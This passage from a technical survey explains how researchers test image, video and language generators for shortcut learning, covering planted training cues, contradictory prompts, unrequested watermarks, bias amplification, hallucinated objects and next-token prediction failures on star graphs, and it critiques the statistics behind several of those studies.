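### Combinations left out of training

With simple images, a tester can still control exactly which combinations a model has seen and check its output with classifiers. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in ten colours. All combinations of digit and colour were equally common in one training set, some were more common than others in a second, and some were missing from a third. The score is the share of generated images in which the classifiers recognise both the requested digit and the requested colour.

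Gaudi and colleagues requested each combination in two ways. One was to give the network both conditions together. The other was to add up their separate effects:

estimate without conditions + (estimate with digit − estimate without) + (estimate with colour − estimate without).

This second way lets a user combine conditions freely, or subtract one to exclude it, but it works only if the effects of digit and colour are independent. Gaudi and colleagues propose CoInD, which adds a penalty during training for any difference between this sum and the network's estimate when given both conditions.

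| Combinations in training | Both conditions together | Separate effects added | Separate effects added, with CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| All, unevenly common | 99.98% | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| Some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% | 52.38% |

The last row covers only the missing combinations. In the middle row, the link between digit and colour did no measurable harm as long as the network received both conditions together. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a classifier misclassified 40% of its worst group even though the training set contained examples of it. One likely reason is that a generator given both conditions can learn each combination separately, whereas the classifier has to infer the bird type from an image whose background suggests the wrong type. Results might still be worse for a combination with only a handful of training images.

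Adding the separate effects brings the spurious correlation back. If most 4s in the training data are green, the effect of "4" includes a pull towards green, which works against a request for pink. The error comes from treating the effect of "4" as independent of colour, even though the network has learned the correlation in the data correctly.

The same bias affects requests that leave the colour open. Gaudi and colleagues asked models trained on the uneven data for a 4 in any colour and measured the variety of colours by their entropy. The ordinary model scored 1.71 bits, equivalent to about 3.3 equally common colours out of a possible ten, and CoInD scored 2.63 bits, equivalent to about 6.2. Whether the greater variety is an improvement depends on whether the user wants colours in the same proportions as the training data.

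CoInD also did well on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six attributes, such as the shape and size of an object. The training images included only combinations that differ from one starting combination in a single attribute. On unseen combinations, CoInD had a classifier-based score of 91.10%, compared with 51.56% for ordinary training. The dataset contains the correct picture for every combination, so Gaudi and colleagues could also compare the pixels of the generated and correct images. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, CoInD scored 0.97 and ordinary training scored 0.86.

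Photographs of faces were much harder. The researchers removed all smiling men from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and then asked for images of them. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using the features of an image-recognition network. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

| Method | Request | Both attributes recognised | FID |
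|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Together | 2.51% | 61.21 |
| CoInD | Together | 8.63% | 43.97 |
| Ordinary training | Separate effects added | 10.55% | 95.41 |
| CoInD | Separate effects added | 8.79% | 43.76 |
| One model per attribute | Separate effects added | 24.20% | 80.40 |

When the effects are added separately, CoInD beats the alternatives only on FID. Both alternatives produced more images that the classifiers recognised as smiling men, although Gaudi and colleagues write that CoInD outperforms them on both scores. Some of CoInD's failures may be faint smiles. When the researchers strengthened the effect of "smiling", the smiles became more obvious and the classifiers recognised a larger share of the images. A tester who uses a classifier as judge should therefore look at a sample of the failures to see whether the attribute is absent or only weak.

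These results suggest that diffusion models rarely produce combinations missing from their training data, but how often they do so depends on how long they have trained, as Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. Their training images showed coloured shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation always went together. To identify new combinations in the output, they used a nearly perfect classifier trained on all combinations. Early in training, many outputs had new combinations, but the images did not yet resemble the data. In a middle period, the images were better and some combinations were still new. Later, the model reproduced the training data almost perfectly and new combinations became rare.

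The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues counted the new combinations that appeared in samples, but did not measure how reliably a user could obtain a particular one. Some of the combinations counted early in training may also have been poor images that the classifier had to put in some category. Still, their result means that a score for missing combinations applies only to the stage of training at which it was measured. A tester comparing two training methods should compare them at several stages, since the method that fits the training data faster could otherwise seem more prone to shortcuts.

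### Prompts that contradict usual associations

Testers of large text-to-image models write prompts that go against associations the model probably has. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) say that concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with some concept C that is incompatible with B. For example, a request for a butterfly in a bee's hive often produces a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly could be in a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers.

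FLUX, an image model released in 2024, drew a woman holding a pen when given the prompt "a woman writing with a dart". Researchers mapped which parts of the picture each word influenced. Both "writing" and "dart" affected the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence there.

The early steps of a diffusion model fix the layout and the main areas of colour, and later steps can hardly change them. When Huberman and colleagues requested a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps produced a night sky with a moon. They then used a prompt with a dog and a bird for the early steps and switched to the wolf and the bat later, which produced a daytime scene with the right animals. This is a kind of paired edit, and it indicates that the words for the animals had caused the night setting. It worked only with suitable substitutes. When the early prompt used a rat in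 place of the bat, the layout had nothing in the air, and the final picture showed a wolf with bat wings.

Huberman and colleagues turned this into a method, SAP, in which a language model writes the substitute prompts. They tested it on three sets of prompts. Whoops! has 500 prompts that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard consists of 100 especially difficult ones from the same collection, and ContraBench has 40 new prompts that ChatGPT proposed and people filtered. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, rated how well each picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the ratings by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20:

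| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with SAP | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| FLUX | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX with SAP | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |

FLUX scored 93.5 on simple prompts without contradictions, and 93.1 with SAP. It did much worse on contradictory prompts, with a gap of 36 points between simple prompts and ContraBench. Associations may not be the only reason, because the contradictory prompts may also describe more complicated scenes. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX both date from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

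The gains from SAP are better evidence that associations play a part, because SAP changes the wording only for the early steps and keeps the final request the same. In a study, 61 participants judged SAP's picture the better match for the prompt in 81% of comparisons with FLUX and 70% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 3.

Results on Whoops-Hard need some caution, because selecting prompts that one model finds difficult can favour any method compared with that model. If a model fails on a prompt partly by chance, it will often do better on a second attempt without any change to the model. FLUX was 4 points behind Stable Diffusion 3 on all of Whoops! but 11 points behind on the difficult prompts, as one would expect if FLUX's failures had influenced the selection. A tester can avoid this by selecting prompts with one set of random starting noise and scoring the models with another.

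Some prompts test abilities that have little to do with associations. Huberman and colleagues attribute a third of SAP's remaining failures to general limits of the image model, such as difficulty with exact quantities and orientations. A model could fail on "A white glove has 6 fingers" because gloves nearly always have five fingers, or because it cannot count, in which case it would also fail when asked for six apples.

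Whoops! offers a simple way to separate the two. It starts with a description of two things that normally occur together, then replaces one of them with something less compatible. A tester can extend each pair of descriptions to four prompts, as with the gull and the woodpecker earlier, to cancel out most of the general difficulty of drawing each thing.

A score based only on the requested objects can also miss an error in style. Huberman and colleagues found that FLUX often drew unrealistic scenes, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, as cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photograph. The picture may contain all the requested objects, but the model has replaced the requested style with the one that usually accompanies such scenes. The tester should therefore check the style separately.

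### Features that nobody requested

Generators also add things that the prompt does not mention. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, noticed that Stable Diffusion often put watermarks on pictures of indoor furniture and on portraits. They suspected that the training images contained watermarks that the captions left out. To test this, they built the Implicit Concept Dataset, which has three parts, and continued to train Stable Diffusion on each:

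| Feature | Training images with it | Generated images with it |
|---|---|---|
| QR code | 25% | 74.6% |
| Watermark | 50% | 30.4% |
| Text | 100% | 71.8% |

Detection software counted the features in the output. For watermarks, the researchers also trained the model on images without any, and the software still found watermarks in 7.1% of the output. These may be false detections or real watermarks left over from the original training, so only about 23 of the 30.4 points clearly come from the watermarks in the new data.

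The researchers' own method for removing unwanted features reduced the share of images with a detected QR code to 5.4%, so the software seldom mistakes ordinary parts of these cartoon images for a code. Most of the 74.6% must therefore be real detections.

An ordinary quality score can also hide the problem. As the watermark model trained, its FID generally improved even though a growing share of its images had watermarks. The images were becoming more like the target images in most other respects, which outweighed the effect of the watermarks on the score.

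Users could not turn watermarks off through the prompt. In 1,000 images from the original Stable Diffusion, the word "watermark" in the prompt had almost no correlation with a watermark in the picture (−0.08). Telling the retrained model to avoid watermarks reduced the share of images with them only from 30.4% to 27.7%. A tester therefore cannot rely on comparing prompts with and without the word, and has to count the watermarks in the outputs.

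These experiments show that a model copies features its captions do not explain, but they do not show which words in a prompt make those features appear. A tester could find out by planting QR codes only in training pictures of one subject, such as cats. If prompts about cats produced codes more often than other prompts, that would show the model had linked the two.

### Does a generator exaggerate its training data?

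The share of images with QR codes tripled between the training data and the output, while the share with watermarks fell. Researchers have often reported that models exaggerate the social associations in their training data, which they call bias amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that much of this exaggeration can come from how testers choose the training images for comparison.

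They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the public dataset on which it trained. For each occupation they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a classifier to estimate the percentage of women. They defined amplification as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive number means that the output is further from an even split than the training data. The researchers left out occupations in which the majority changed from one sex to the other.

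Amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points when the output was compared with training images whose captions named the occupation. But 59.5% of those captions stated the person's gender, and they stated it more often when that gender was unusual for the job. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the model's output should resemble the training images whose captions don't mention it either.

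Women made up 25% of all training images of engineers, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. They also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. The model therefore amplified the imbalance by 15 points relative to all the training images, but by zero relative to those whose captions, like the prompt, didn't mention gender.

Seshadri and colleagues then made the captions and the prompts more alike in several ways:

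| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure is too low for judging open prompts, because many of those captions state the gender, and a model that follows them will automatically match the training images. The 2.05 figure avoids this problem, but the model was trained on these captions and may reproduce the images paired with them. Seshadri and colleagues call this comparison a lower bound. The 4.35 figure is more relevant for new prompts, though it varied from 1.11 to 8.72 depending on the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at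 work" produced mostly women.

When the captions did state the gender, the generated person matched it in 98.4% of cases. The old model's output therefore rarely contradicted the prompt on gender, at least for captions from its own training data. The model's associations mainly affected the output when the prompt didn't specify gender.

The corrected comparison shows whether the model departs from its training data. It does not make the output more balanced, so someone who types "a photo of the face of an engineer" still gets women in 10% of the pictures. For a tester concerned with what users see, that percentage matters more than the amplification.

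### Video: which attribute survives a conflict

If a test scene follows known laws of physics, the tester can calculate how its objects should move and compare the generated video with the result. Kang, Yue and colleagues, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes. The models received the first few frames and generated the rest, and software measured each object's speed from the pixels.

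For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos. This is nearly perfect, since measuring the correct videos with the same software gave an error of 0.010. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the error rose to 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

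New combinations of familiar objects were easier for the models than values outside the training range. In another experiment, each video contained four of eight possible objects, and Kang and colleagues kept ten of the 70 combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible when the models had trained on 600,000 videos, and 10% when they had trained on 6 million. Rare combinations and values outside the training range are therefore different problems, and a tester should report them separately.

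The most direct shortcut test in the study makes two attributes conflict. The researchers trained a model on videos in which all balls were red and all squares were blue, then gave it the opening frames of a video with a red square. Soon after those frames, the model could turn the square into a red ball, the combination it had seen in training. By comparing attributes in pairs, the researchers found that models kept colour most strongly, followed by size, speed and then shape.

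This is the generative version of the experiment in which Scimeca, Oh and colleagues showed classifiers a small blue triangle, and both kinds of model favoured colour over shape. The video model's choice is more clearly an error, though, because the opening frames showed a square. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training example instead of learning a general rule. The ranking may partly reflect the values chosen for each attribute. Red and blue differ in every pixel of an object, while a ball and a square of similar size differ only at the edges. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with more similar colours and more distinct shapes.

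*VACT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests finished text-to-video models by varying the prompt. Yang and colleagues asked Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for a video of a stone being thrown into a swimming pool, then for one of a feather. Both videos showed a clear splash, although a feather is too light to make one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had linked splashes to anything that hits water, regardless of its weight or speed.

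Their system automates such tests in four steps:

1. A language model lists the causes and outcomes in a scene, such as an object's density, size and speed and whether there is a splash. It also writes a rule for each outcome, with every cause and outcome reduced to yes or no.
2. It writes prompts with different combinations of causes.
3. The video model generates 30 to 45 videos for each set of rules.
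4. A model that can interpret video answers yes-or-no questions about each one.

Yang and colleagues had five students rate the rules without knowing who wrote them. The language model's rules averaged 3.73 out of 4, and rules by three other students averaged 3.65.

Ten video models, all from early 2025 or before, did poorly on 60 sets of rules. The requested causes appeared correctly in only 58% to 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The outcome followed the rule for the requested causes in 53% to 59% of cases. A model that always showed the same outcome, such as a splash, would get 50%, because the prompts called for each outcome half the time.

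Yet the outcomes were fairly consistent. When the requested causes were the same, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome was at most 0.10, meaning that at most about 11% of videos had a different result. Yang and colleagues infer that the models often produce a fixed outcome whatever the causes, and they confirmed this by looking at some of the videos. This consistency distinguishes a shortcut from random error, which would have made the outcomes vary.

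The researchers also scored each outcome against the causes that actually appeared in the video, and the models did better, scoring 70% to 76%. These scores may reflect some knowledge of the rules, but a model that always produced the same outcome could score as high. Suppose only heavy objects should make a splash, and a model draws a heavy object in 70% of videos whatever the prompt and always adds a splash. It would be right in 70% of videos without taking weight into account. A tester can rule this out by computing the score separately for videos with heavy and light objects and averaging the two, which would give this model 50%.

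Yang and colleagues also tried prompts that stated the outcome as well as the causes. This hardly helped, and the models showed what the prompt described in 55% to 63% of cases. Such prompts are useful for testing because the model doesn't have to work out the physics. If a prompt describes a feather landing on a pool without a splash and the video shows a splash, the model has failed to follow an explicit request.

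## Text generation: cues in the prompt, the image and the answer so far

A text can express the same mistake in many ways, so searching for a particular word can miss it. Suppose a model that describes photographs tends to mention a fire hydrant in any street scene, even when there isn't one. One description may mention "a red hydrant", another "a fireplug", and a third "a water point for firefighters". A search for "hydrant" would find only the first. Another language model could judge the descriptions, but it may also rely on shortcuts.

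Most tests of text generators restrict the answer to yes or no or a few options, or check only one property of it, such as whether the final number of a calculation is correct. This makes scoring more reliable but changes the task. For example, a model may have a different error rate when asked "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" than when asked to describe the image, because only the first prompt names the object.

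### Cues planted in the training examples

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of good and bad answers, which is called post-training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in these examples and compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers word by word.
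- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses good and bad answers but doesn't need them in pairs.

DPO has the same loss as the reward models described earlier, except that the reward is β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π is the language model being trained and π₀ is the same model before training. A cue that separates good answers from bad ones therefore affects the language model without going through a separate reward model.

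The researchers trained three Llama models from 2024, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at 10% and then at 90%:

| Task | Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Good answers contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
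| Arithmetic | Correct results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document | Good answers contain a keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a document | Good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document | The answer is in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
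| Questions on a document | The good answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Following instructions | Good answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On two other instruction tasks, average scores were between 0% and 13% at both strengths, too low to show much of a fall.

SFT was the most vulnerable method when the strength of the planted patterns rose from 10% to 90%. Its scores fell by 36 and 12 points on two of the document tasks, while DPO never lost more than 3 points. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO suit arithmetic, while SFT suits questions about documents. But those methods already led on those tasks at 10%, and without a version at zero strength, we can't tell whether their leads are related to the planted patterns, so the change from 10% to 90% is more informative.

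DPO's scores may be stable only because it changed the models very little, which would have kept them from learning much of anything, including a shortcut. SFT went through the data three times, with a learning rate about seven times that of DPO, which went through it once. DPO's scores on the document tasks all lie between 28.4% and 31.1%, whatever the pattern. Comparing these scores with those of the original models would show how much the models learned from DPO.

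Accuracy is also a poor measure of some of these patterns. A model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly, so the models may have learned the date and keyword patterns even though their scores stayed nearly flat. A better measure is how often the planted word appears in answers that don't call for it.

The largest fall in the table arguably doesn't come from a shortcut, because when 90% of the good answers are "no answer", a model can learn to give that reply to everything without using any feature of the question or the document. The position of the answer in the text, by contrast, is a cue. To confirm that it causes the 12-point fall, a tester could check whether the errors are concentrated among questions whose answer is near the beginning.

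### Sentence structure as a cue

A prompt's grammar can also correlate with its subject. If most training questions about places have the same form, a model might rely on the form and neglect the words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took the question "Where is Paris located?" and replaced most of its words but kept its grammatical pattern. A model still answered "France" to the resulting question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

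They define a sentence's structure as its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun. A structure t is a possible cue for a subject d if P(t | d) is much larger than P(t), that is, if t is much more common in texts on that subject than in texts in general.

To test the effect under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples about pairs such as a city and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. The sentences stated only that the two things were related, so putting a fact about a city into the structure used for genres would not change the right answer.

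The table gives the percentage of test prompts that the models completed with the original answer, first in the structure that went with the subject in training and then in one from another subject:

| Wording of the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
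| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Accuracy roughly halved when the facts appeared in another subject's structure, and larger models did no better. Prompts with antonyms no longer express the relation that the answer fits, so a high score on them is a bad sign. The models treated antonyms and synonyms almost alike as long as the structure was familiar.

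Structure alone cannot be the cue, however, because scores fell to between 13% and 24% when the prompts used random words with the same parts of speech. Antonym prompts can keep most of the original words, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", so the models may have recognised a familiar phrase rather than a grammatical pattern. Either would be a shortcut, but they need different fixes, because more varied grammar in the training data would not help much if the cue is a few words.

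Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models with prompt templates from FlanV2, a public training collection. On one task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% on prompts whose structure counted as familiar and 36% on the others. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% and 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

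These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the researchers decided which structures were familiar. They could not see the training data of every model, so they counted a structure as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with the original template, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. If a model fails on half of the templates for reasons unrelated to the subject, it will probably also fail on versions of them with synonyms. The test will then show a large gap even though the model has linked no structure to any subject.

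Some of the results also seem to come from very few prompts. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop with synonyms, from 100% to 44%, but its four scores for familiar structures are all multiples of one eighth, which is consistent with only eight prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They also did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering. The experiment with planted structures is therefore much better evidence than the results for finished models.

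### Cues in an accompanying image

A multimodal language model receives an image along with the prompt, so it can pick up the same links between objects and scenes as a detector. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for such cues. For each object, their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often accompany the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and the system filters out unsuitable ones.
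2. A separate detector scores every photograph for the presence of each proposed cue.
3. The system takes the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores for a cue and the same number with the lowest.
4. The multimodal model answers three versions of the question whether the object is in the picture.
5. The system compares the share of "yes" answers in the two groups and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

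A "yes" for a photograph without the object is a false report. The table gives averages over many objects, first for photographs without the cue and then for those with it:

| Model | False reports, COCO | False reports, ImageNet | Objects recognised, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 1.8% → 13.5% | 0.5% → 12.1% | 80.1% → 95.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.8% → 18.1% | 0.5% → 9.0% | 80.0% → 95.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 2.7% → 21.8% | 1.0% → 18.4% | 79.6% → 95.6% |
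| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% → 11.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% | 67.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.3% → 6.8% | 1.9% → 18.8% | 86.4% → 96.9% |

Hosseini and colleagues also found the problem in a newer model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. It made about half as many false reports as Qwen2-VL on COCO photographs with the cue, but more on ImageNet. The system picks the worst cue for each model separately, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

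As with missed objects in detection, a ratio can make a small change look large. GPT-4o-mini has the largest ratio on ImageNet, a 26-fold rise, but also the smallest difference, 5 points. Hosseini and colleagues write that false reports were at least 18 times as common with the cue on ImageNet, but for Qwen3.5 they were only about 10 times as common.

Choosing the largest of many gaps also exaggerates the effect, just as picking the worst cell of a balanced test set does. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of photographs regardless of what else they show, and the system tries 20 irrelevant cues with 50 photographs in each group. The gap for any one cue will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points, and if the gaps are independent, the largest will average about 11 points. Averaging over many objects doesn't remove this bias, because the system picks the largest gap for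 each object. A tester can avoid it by choosing the cue on half the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half.

If the true rate of false reports is 1%, the same calculation gives only about 4 points, so chance cannot explain most of those gaps. Hosseini and colleagues also compared their results with random rankings and found the gaps statistically significant.

The false reports on ImageNet have a different problem, because its labels normally name only one main object per photograph. A picture of a bird feeder may therefore contain an unlabelled bird. A "yes" would then be correct but count as false, and this would happen more often when the cue is present. COCO has more complete labels, but the researchers still had to exclude keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because so many were unlabelled.

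To make sure the object was absent, they also removed the parts of the image that contained it before the model processed the rest. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it, compared with 5.5% of completely black images. The model may have inferred the object from the shape of the gap, as with the blocked-out objects described earlier, but the gap is there with or without the cue. The 20-point difference between pictures with and without the cue is therefore better evidence of reliance on the cue than either rate alone.

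Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Having Qwen2-VL describe the picture before answering reduced its false reports with the cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but also reduced the share of real objects it recognised without the cue from 91.9% to 82.3%. The model had apparently become less likely to answer "yes" in general. A tester who measured only false reports would have mistaken this for a clear improvement.

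### Test questions built from a model's errors

SpurLens looks for cues that GPT-4 suggests in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 questions about photographs and collected the 11,225 that it answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, the model inferred from a person holding an umbrella that the weather was rainy, although the sun was visible.

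For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. The benchmark, SpuriVerse, consists of these questions, their original photographs and, for each question, the ten generated pictures with the cue.

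Its format is closer to classification than to free text, since every question comes with a few possible answers, including the one the cue suggests. Yang, Lee and colleagues chose this format so they could tell which answer the cue would produce. They acknowledge that it hides any mistake that is not among the options.

They tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are four of them, with the percentage of correct answers:

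| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o scored low on the original photographs because the researchers included only questions it had already answered wrongly. But all the other models did worse than random guessing, which would be very unlikely if the questions were merely difficult. They must have favored the wrong answers, so different models evidently make many of the same mistakes.

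The second selection step is less reliable because each group has only ten pictures. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on any picture, with or without the cue, its score will still be at least 30 points lower with the cue in about 11% of cases, purely by chance. With three independent models, the chance that at least one shows such a drop is about 30%. Some of the 124 questions may therefore have passed by luck. The ordinary questions are also a loose comparison, since they concern different photographs and subjects. The generated pictures without the cue would be a better control because they go with the same questions.

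Yang, Lee and colleagues also trained two models on the generated pictures for some cues and tested them on other cues. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the original photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene, and that it had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

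A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to avoid the obvious option, because the answer that the picture most strongly suggests is wrong in every training example. That would be a new shortcut that works on SpuriVerse and fails on ordinary questions, which matches the scores. Adding ordinary questions to the training data made this failure less severe, and the model scored 64.8% on the original photographs and 74.5% on ordinary questions. A tester could separate the two explanations by training on equal numbers of pictures with and without the cue, so that the obvious option would be right half the time.

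### The answer so far as a cue

A language model writes one word at a time, and each new word depends on the prompt and on the words already written. During ordinary training, the words already written come from the correct answer. For a prompt p and a correct answer r₁, r₂, …, training maximises

Σ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that the earlier words can act as a cue. Their example is a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write down the path between them. A small graph might look like this:

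- Connections: 40→3, 5→12, 8→31, 3→27, 12→8, 5→40
- Start: 5
- Goal: 27
- Correct answer: 5, 40, 3, 27

The only difficult step is the first, where the model has to choose between 12 and 40. It can solve this by working backwards from the goal, since 27 comes after 3 and 3 comes after 40. The later steps would then be easy, but in training there is an easier way to get them right. When the model has to predict 3, its input already includes 40 from the correct answer, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 40, without using the goal.

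Once the model has learned this trick, it can learn to use the goal only from the first step. Working backwards from the goal takes several lookups, and a mistake in any of them gives the wrong first step, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If the model has to combine l operations, each with |C| candidates, it may have to search |C|^l combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed grows at least this fast.

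They trained three kinds of model on 200,000 graphs each until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size, the models did about as well as picking an arm at random. The models found the right path about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result for several graph sizes.

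Unlike most shortcuts, this one shows up on ordinary test data, but only if the model has to write the whole answer without being given the correct earlier words. If the tester supplies those words at every step, as training does, a model that guesses the first step in the small graph above will get 50% of first steps right and 100% of the second and third steps. Its average accuracy will be 83%, although it finds the path only half the time.

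Bachmann and Nagarajan checked their explanation in three ways. First, they started the answer with a randomly chosen arm, and the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it was wrong. This shows that the models had learned to follow connections, but a model that could plan might also follow a wrong arm to its end, since no connection leads from there back to the right one.

The second check is more convincing. The researchers trained the models to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, where each step has only one possible continuation. The models learned the task much better this way, so the graphs were not too difficult for them.

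Third, they replaced the earlier words of the correct answer with a meaningless placeholder during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. The models then solved the task, including the first step, on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs they could not even fit the training data. The successes are good evidence that the visible answer caused the failure, but this training method is not a dependable remedy.

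### Training on several words at once

Later researchers looked for better remedies. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changed the training data by placing a later part of the path before the answer as a hint. Others used multi-token training, in which the model predicts several future words at each step, so it can't rely only on the word just before each one.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the star-graph test with two arms of five points each. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many examples they used. Training the model to predict one extra word raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples, even though the finished model still wrote one word at a time.

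Huang and colleagues found that removing the shortcut is only part of the reason multi-token training works. They designed a second task in which the path branches at every point, so the previous word never determines the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data, as expected without the shortcut, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. A tester who compares a repaired model with an ordinary one needs a control like this, because a repair may improve performance in ways unrelated to the shortcut.

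However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token methods made models clearly worse at predicting the next word in stories.

Star-graph tasks have only one right answer, which makes them easy to score but unlike most writing. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore designed tasks with many right answers in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. In one task, the model has learned a network of parents and children and must produce new groups of two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to choose the parent before it produces the children, even though the parent comes last, much as someone writing a pun has to think of the connection before writing the words that lead up to it.

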